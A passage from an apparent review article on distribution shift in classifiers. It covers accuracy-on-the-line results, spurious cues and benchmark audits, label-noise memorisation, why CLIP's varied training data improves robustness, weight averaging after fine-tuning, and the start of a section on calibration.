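| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
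| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Most of these lines fit the data very closely. The fit is weak for the camera traps, where the line explains little more than half of the variation among networks trained from scratch.

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. This held even for training sets as small as 1% of CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, including ImageNetV2, a line predicts to within one percentage point the accuracy under shift of any model trained in the ordinary way.

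Making a model worse can move it off the line, so the line isn't a mathematical necessity. If the Wide ResNet that scored 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 89.7% on the new version of its test set answered at random half of the time, it would score about 53% on the original test set and 50% on the new one. A line through the unmodified Wide ResNet and the random-features model predicts about 37% on the new images, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of about 13 points.

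On some shifts, accuracy does not closely follow standard accuracy. On Camelyon17, the tissue images, models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. One possible cause is that many patches from the same slide look alike, so the test set holds fewer independent examples than its size suggests. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, accuracy under shift became more variable there too.

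Some CIFAR-10 corruptions also broke the pattern. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel, was among the worst, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44.

### A simple model that produces a line

Suppose two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ features that follow bell curves centred on $\mu$ for the first class and $-\mu$ for the second, all with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts $+1$ if the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is positive.

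The answer is correct whenever $y(w \cdot x)$ is positive. That quantity follows a bell curve with mean $w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the list of weights as a vector. The accuracy is therefore

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|w\|}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The probit of a model's accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, is the fraction inside the brackets.

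Now let the shift multiply the class centres by $a$ and the standard deviation by $g$. The fraction is then $a/g$ times its old value:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{a}{g}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$$

The weights appear in this equation only through the standard accuracy, so all linear classifiers lie on one line, whichever features they use. If $a/g$ is 0.8, a model with 90% standard accuracy has a probit of 1.28, which falls to 1.03 under shift, or 84.7% accuracy. A model with 80% standard accuracy falls to 75.0%.

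The theorem that Miller and colleagues prove also lets the class centres move in a random direction $\Delta$, so that $\mu' = a\mu + c\Delta$, where $c$ is the size of the move. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left| \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') - \frac{a}{g}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) \right| \le \frac{c}{g\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

When there are many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights fixed beforehand, so a move in that direction hardly affects the classifier's answers. With $c = 0.5$, $g = \sigma = 1$ and 95% probability, the bound is 0.14 for 100 features, or about 3 percentage points for a model near 85%. For 100,000 features, it is about a tenth of a percentage point.

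This proof requires the direction to be independent of the model, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the shift to hurt a particular model, or a model whose pretraining data contained information about the shift.

Accuracy under shift can also stop following standard accuracy if the noise changes shape. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is 84% accurate. After adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, the classifier using the first is still 76% accurate, but the one using the second falls to 54%. If the added noise had matched each feature's own standard deviation, both would have been 76% accurate.

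Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10's images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The Gaussian model thus accounts for one real exception, though it is much simpler than real data. For example, its line always passes through 50% on both axes, while the lines for real datasets usually also need an offset.

### What happens when a spurious cue changes

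A spurious cue breaks the line when the shift acts on a feature that the models rely on. Let one feature be an animal's shape and another its background, each with a mean of 1 for cows and −1 for camels, a standard deviation of 1, and independent noise. A classifier gives the shape a weight of 1 and the background a weight of $v$. If the shift multiplies the background's mean by $m$, the accuracy becomes

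$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + mv}{\sqrt{1 + v^2}}\right)$$

| Weight on background ($v$) | Standard accuracy ($m = 1$) | Cue half as strong ($m = 0.5$) | Cue reversed ($m = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

If the cue reverses, the models with the highest standard accuracy do worst. If it only weakens by half, all three models that use the background still beat the shape-only model. The model with equal weights falls behind the shape-only model once the cue drops below about 41% of its original strength. Accuracy under shift can therefore rise with standard accuracy even when models rely heavily on spurious cues, as long as those cues remain fairly useful in the test data.

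### Do the benchmarks contain harmful changes in cues?

Ordinary training uses every cue that predicts the label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that in many popular benchmarks, none of those cues becomes harmful in the test data. A method that discards some of them can then only lose accuracy, so the benchmark's design guarantees that ordinary training wins.

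They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words. The cue's correlation with the label must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the table above, the reversed cue meets this condition and the half-strength cue does not.

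Colored MNIST can test robustness to spurious cues because its colour cue reverses in the test domain. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, which they conclude makes them unsuitable for such tests. They identify only a few suitable datasets, and suggest looking for real-world events, such as a pandemic, that change a cue.

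Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays that had picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after they diagnose the condition. This shortcut would raise the model's accuracy on a test set in which most patients with collapsed lungs already have tubes, but it wouldn't help with the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have tubes yet.

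Accuracy under shift also depends on the choice of training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a domain to the training data of Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in the new domain, as it did in the old ones, accuracy on the reversed domain remained far below the typical accuracy. When the new domain reversed the relationship between colour and label, most of that gap closed.

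Other researchers had noticed similar gaps in the benchmarks. *OoD-Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which new kinds of image appear, from correlation shift, in which a cue's relation to the label changes. It notes that research had concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the commonly used benchmarks a single classifier can do well in every domain. Those benchmarks therefore leave out strong concept shift.

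The audit is a good reason not to treat a tie on these datasets as evidence about reversed cues. But several of the datasets record real changes of hospital, camera or region, so a developer who expects a similar change still has reason to prefer whatever does best on them.

### Failures hidden in the average

A dataset might also contain harmful changes that affect only some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. A program then looked for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which the models with higher standard accuracy did worse:

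$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^d} \; \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda \big(S - \|s\|_1\big)^2$$

Each of the $d$ examples has an entry in $s$ between 0 (left out) and 1 (included). The first term is the correlation, across models, between standard accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

A program that searches through thousands of examples will find some strange subset by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the examples using some of the models and measured the correlations on others. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column is for an equal number of the examples that models most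 often got wrong.

| Shifted test data | Subset size | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
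| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Objects (VLCS) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and the comments because the subsets are large and the hardest examples show no such reversal. For the X-rays, the correlation also stays negative, at −0.83, with a slightly smaller subset of 50,000. For VLCS and the camera traps, the selected examples behave much like the hardest ones, given standard errors of about 0.15 to 0.18. At hospital 5 and on the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of models may account for the negative figure.

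The high correlations over all of Camelyon17 also seem to conflict with the scattered results of Miller and colleagues. The two studies used different models and splits of the data. A set of models that includes many poor ones can have a high correlation even if the good ones vary a lot.

A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not its size. Suppose one model is 70% accurate on all the X-rays and another is 75% accurate. On the selected 77% of images, the first could score 72% and the second 71% if the second did much better on the remaining images (about 88% versus 63%). Many pairs like this would give a strongly negative correlation, even though the models with higher overall accuracy would score only one point lower on the subset.

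Some of the subsets have recognisable content. Models that did better on X-rays overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or an enlarged central chest area. In the camera-trap data, OODSelect tended to pick infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden bobcats, and to leave out daylight pictures with a bobcat in the middle. Most of the datasets have no such records, and automatic descriptions by language and vision models gave inconsistent results.

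Wrong labels could produce the same reversal, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often, but results from vision-language models count against this explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested these models without training them on the tasks, and found positive correlations on the selected examples, including 0.94 for the X-rays. If the labels were mostly wrong, the better vision-language models should have scored worse as well. The researchers caution that these correlations aren't evidence of robustness, since both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

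### Memorising wrong labels

Label errors in the training data can make accuracy under shift fall as standard accuracy rises across a whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different shares of wrong labels until the networks fitted every training example. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but the correlation became negative when many were.

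They found the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images with a spurious link between region and label and a label-noise rate of 0.5. The reversal disappeared when the labels were clean, so spurious cues alone were not enough to cause it in these experiments. It also disappeared when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training ended early, although the positive correlation was then weaker.

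To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details that happen to distinguish that example from its neighbours. Each detail may have little influence, but a shift can move many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 1 to each irrelevant feature and scores a correctly classified input 10 above the threshold. A shift moves each feature independently, by 0.2 on average in the wrong direction, with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 such features, the shift lowers the score by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the answer changes 16% of the time. With 100 features, it lowers the score by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the answer changes 84% of the time.

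Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for linear classifiers. In their simulations, a larger training set with noisy labels raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment shows that this reversal can happen on real images, but its noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than most developers would accept, so it doesn't show how common the reversal is.

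### Does robustness on one test predict robustness on another?

If a method made models robust in general, a model that beat the line on one shifted test should tend to beat it on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues checked this for language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly measured accuracy on the original task and on seven shifted test sets.

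For each shifted test set, they predicted accuracy from standard accuracy and kept the residual, the difference between actual and predicted accuracy. This is similar to effective robustness, but it compares stages of training instead of finished models. They then correlated the residuals from different test sets. Some pairs of test sets had strongly positive correlations and others had negative correlations, and the sign for a given pair often depended on the model. Neither larger models nor a different training set produced a clearer pattern.

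The raw scores varied widely too. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would score 50%. The study covers one task and models that are now old, with at most 128 training examples per run. Still, its results don't support the idea that models have a general robustness that one shifted test set could measure.

Benchmarks designed for spurious cues also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

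Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for such a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others whose difficulty comes from spurious cues to a similar degree. They measure that degree by

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

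The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the cue. $K$ is high when reweighting helps a lot. It was 2.39 for CelebA, the celebrity portraits, and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore probably conflict because they test different problems. CelebA and Waterbirds did well on all three requirements. MultiNLI failed the third, and ImageNetBG, which tests the use of backgrounds, met none. Bell and colleagues recommend calculating $K$ for one's own data and choosing the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value.

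### What this means for robustness methods

The dispute weakens the negative verdict mainly for methods that try to remove spurious cues, such as IRM, because most of the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used gave these methods little opportunity to do better. But even on Colored MNIST, which does contain a shift in a spurious cue, IRM's advantage depended on the rule for choosing a model. Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA depended on labelled groups. Better benchmarks might show that some method works without such help, but this has not yet been shown. The dispute does not affect the weak results on new photographs of ordinary objects, because developers do encounter that kind of shift.

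The X-ray results suggest that developers can't safely choose a model by standard accuracy alone when they have no data from the place of use. That policy would be safe if accuracy under shift always rose with standard accuracy, but a model that improves on both the standard test and the average score at the new hospital may still be worse for some patients. OODSelect can't be used to detect this in advance, since it needs labelled examples from the new hospital and hundreds of trained models. A hospital can check with less effort by labelling some of its own cases and comparing the model's accuracy across patient groups, but this will reveal only failures that line up with the groups it has recorded.

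## Why does more varied training data help where methods do not?

Extra training data gave the clearest gains in the ImageNet comparison by Taori and colleagues, but those gains were small and unreliable. A year later, CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures instead of class labels, achieved much larger gains. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shift. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its loss function and its use of language, so it wasn't obvious which of these caused the improvement.

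### How CLIP works

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Suppose a training batch has $N$ pairs, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the lists for the $i$th picture and its caption, scaled to length 1. The loss is

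$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how similar picture $i$ is to caption $j$, with a maximum of 1. The first term trains the networks to make each picture more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second trains them to make each caption more similar to its own picture than to the other pictures. This is called a contrastive loss because it compares right pairs with wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. At its starting value of 0.07, a caption with a similarity of 0.30 gets about four times the weight of one with 0.20. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

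To classify a picture, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task. Zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. On ImageNetV2, it lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that this advantage was largely confined to natural shifts.

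### What made CLIP robust?

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in classification, and the contrastive loss.

To assess the effect of dataset size, they relied on the earlier finding that training on random fractions of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged. They ran new experiments for the other causes.

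To test whether captions made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of them. They then trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method, and the same kind of network on the class labels. On a plot of accuracy under shift against ImageNet accuracy, both networks followed the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. Starting with the original CLIP's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

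Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-style data but removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP models trained on this set have higher effective robustness than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using only that name from each caption as the label. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

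In more than a hundred trials, changing the prompts affected effective robustness only by making the classifier worse. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Models trained with three other contrastive methods on ImageNet pictures without captions had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation was the training distribution. Language helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on a wide range of images that nobody had labelled.

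Most of these models had low accuracy, which leaves open whether the same holds for good classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with an easier task of 100 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained with class labels on 2.4 million pictures from four sources was about as accurate and as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. This is strong evidence that neither captions nor hundreds of millions of pictures are necessary. But the smaller dataset still had about 24,000 pictures per class, compared with 1,300 in ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that a small dataset is enough.

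### Why variety can work when quantity does not

The earlier example of cows and camels suggests how more varied data helps. The model trained in the ordinary way relied on the background because it indicated the correct animal 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the animal's shape. More pictures from the same source would not have changed this.

Suppose the developer instead adds pictures from places where the background is right only half the time. If these make up a share $q$ of the training data, the background is right in $0.95(1-q) + 0.5q$ of all pictures. This falls below the shape's 85% once $q$ exceeds about 22%. An ordinarily trained model then relies on the shape whenever the two cues disagree, and its accuracy in a place with uninformative backgrounds rises from 50% to 85%.

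The added pictures had to include cases where the spurious background cue failed, but the developer didn't have to identify or annotate that cue, as group DRO would require.

### Were the "shifted" pictures already in the training data?

CLIP may also succeed because some of its test images resemble its training data. Sketches and paintings are rare in ImageNet but common on the internet, from which CLIP's training data was collected, so a test on sketches may not be a distribution shift for CLIP.

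In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with a near-duplicate in LAION and 35% on those with no close match.

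The researchers then removed the close matches and retrained CLIP. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar, so the remaining data was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%, so the close matches explained only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

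But the deletion left many other sketches in the data. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, from which CLIP could still learn how sketches look. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in a similarly pruned dataset were renditions, such as drawings and paintings.

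In this second study, they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on most of these labels, and kept only the 57 million LAION pictures that it classified as natural with high confidence. They trained CLIP on these and on three other datasets of the same size, and cleaned the test sets in the same way. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned tests.

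| Training data (57 million pictures) | Natural pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, and the relative loss was similar for datasets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the filter for renditions was tuned for 98% precision and probably missed some.

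Varied photographs seem to help with new photographs even without close matches in the training data, but they are a poor substitute for drawings when the test consists of drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on web data merely creates an illusion of generalisation, which is fair for drawings, but their results for photographs are more favourable. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the CLIP models trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. In the earlier study, deleting the pictures closest to ObjectNet had also barely changed accuracy on ObjectNet (43.7%, down from 44.0%).

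### Which standard test should count?

Researchers had calculated CLIP's effective robustness using ImageNet as the standard test. But CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is slightly shifted data for it. This lowers its ImageNet score and therefore the accuracy the line predicts under shift, which makes CLIP look more robust.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of standard test can reverse which models appear more robust. On ImageNetV2, models trained on YFCC mostly appeared more robust than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the standard test, but mostly appeared less robust when held-out YFCC pictures were the standard test.

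Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy under shift from both standard accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

$$\beta(x,y) = \sigma\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

As before, $\sigma$ converts the result back to an ordinary accuracy. The weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the intercept $b$ come from fitting a plane to the results of many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The next table shows the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION.

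| Shifted test | ImageNet as the only standard test | ImageNet and LAION as standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The second measure also predicts accuracy much better. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation explained rose from 0.22 to 0.98.

CLIP loses its average advantage by this measure but remains accurate on sketches. The LAION test set probably contains drawings, since LAION does, so a model's score on it already reflects some skill with drawings. Shi and colleagues' result is best read as a correction to the explanation for CLIP's higher accuracy on many shifted tests, which comes from what its data cover. There is little sign that CLIP loses less accuracy than other models when the data differ from everything it trained on. The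 new measure requires knowing what a model trained on, so outsiders can't apply it to models with private training data.

### Pictures that pretraining covers poorly

If coverage matters this much, domain generalization methods might still be useful where coverage is poor. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this by fine-tuning a CLIP model on five of the DomainBed datasets. Before fine-tuning, they measured the similarity between each picture and the text for its correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". They discarded pictures with a similarity below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the label often appeared as writing in the picture. Of the remaining pictures, they treated those above 0.21 as well covered by pretraining and the others as poorly covered.

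| Method | Well covered | Poorly covered | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL (aligns features across domains) | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MPA (averages weights during fine-tuning) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| MIRO (keeps features close to CLIP's) | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
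| CLIPood (stays close to CLIP's weights and outputs) | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the target domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

The best methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than 10 points in both groups, a much larger gain than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found with older methods and ImageNet pretraining. But these methods work mainly by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one or by averaging weights. CORAL, which does neither, performed slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

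Even the best methods left a gap of almost 19 points to the target-trained model on the poorly covered pictures, compared with about 6 on the others. The gap was widest on the poorly covered camera-trap photographs, where no method exceeded 25% and the target-trained model scored 83%.

"Poorly covered" is an inference, because Teterwak and colleagues measured how well CLIP matched a picture to its label, not whether CLIP's training data contained similar pictures. Some of these pictures are hard to classify. In many, the labelled object is small, such as a car in front of historic buildings. The target-trained model also did 15 points worse on them, so difficulty explains part of the fall but probably not all of it.

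### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average accuracy in new domains from 71.5% to 65.5% in this comparison. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce errors on the new training data. As Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, some of those weights may already suit a domain that is absent from the data. The loss does not penalize changes that reduce accuracy in that domain. For example, a network fine-tuned only on photographs can lose features it needs for sketches without any increase in the loss.

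Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The less a dataset resembled ImageNet in its pictures and class names combined, the worse the fine-tuned model did (correlation −0.76). The correlation was −0.61 for class names alone but only −0.10 for pictures alone, so unfamiliar classes may have mattered more than unfamiliar-looking pictures.

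A simple remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, known as WiSE-FT:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 0.4. When fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, as an ensemble does. When it changes deeper layers, the two kinds of averaging aren't equivalent, but accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The averaged model runs as fast as a single model.

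Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches on CLIP models that they pretrained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. These are the average effects in percentage points. ImageNet is the only standard test in every row except the last.

| Shifted test | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.12 | 1.72 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.45 | 13.08 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.47 | 16.84 |
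| ObjectNet | −4.07 | 1.52 |
| Average | −1.29 | 8.29 |
| Average, with both standard tests | 2.01 | 4.68 |

Averaging the weights helped on every test, and helped most on renditions and sketches, which LAION covers and ImageNet mostly doesn't. This suggests that averaging recovers abilities from pretraining that fine-tuning had weakened. The advantage shrinks from about 10 points to under 3 when both standard tests count. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that figure, because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

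### Variety or model size?

Models trained on more varied data are often larger too. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, studied the effect of size in twelve models pretrained on microscope images of tissue. The largest had more than a billion parameters. They kept each pretrained network fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features, and tested it on four datasets, most of them for detecting tumours. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

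One test altered the images in eleven ways, including blur, noise and changes to stain colour. Robustness increased only weakly with model size, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.55 depending on the dataset, and the gains levelled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters.

A second test held out whole groups of similar images, so that the test images looked unlike the training images. Average AUC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another, though the larger fall is partly because that dataset's ordinary split had images from the same patients in both the training and test sets, which made the original test easier. The better tissue models lost about 0.07 on average, while the older tissue models and ordinary ResNets lost up to 0.36. The correlation between size and AUC was 0.22, too weak to distinguish reliably from zero.

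Yajnik and colleagues attribute the differences to the diversity of the pretraining data, its relevance to the task, and the design of the models. Their results show that size alone isn't enough, but the twelve models differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate diversity as the cause. The experiment that replaced photographs with renditions is better evidence, because it kept the network and the number of pictures the same. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, also held the number of pictures fixed and made the pictures within each class more varied. CLIP's accuracy on a class then depended less on how common that class was in training. This is a different kind of robustness, but it also suggests that more varied data helps.

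### Choosing data is also a training decision

Developers choose their training data before deployment, so these results show that choices made in training can preserve accuracy under shift. The negative evidence from Taori and colleagues and from DomainBed mainly concerns algorithms applied to a fixed dataset. For a developer who can anticipate a shift, collecting examples of it is usually a better use of effort than developing a new algorithm. The developer should also check whether fine-tuning has made a pretrained model worse outside the new data and, if it has, try averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

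Whoever assembles varied training data still has to guess which hospitals, cameras or styles the model will encounter. A web-scale dataset covers a very broad range, but CLIP's results on camera-trap photographs show that it can still fail to cover a specialised use.

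## Does a model's confidence fall when its accuracy does?

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence falls with it. A hospital could then accept the confident predictions and send the rest to a doctor, even after its patient population had changed. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether users can rely on confidence after such shifts by comparing a standard network with six methods for improving its confidence estimates, using images, text, advertising records and DNA. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse as accuracy fell for every method, though much less for some than for others.

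### Where confidence comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the logits for cow, camel and horse are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the model predicts a cow with 84% confidence.

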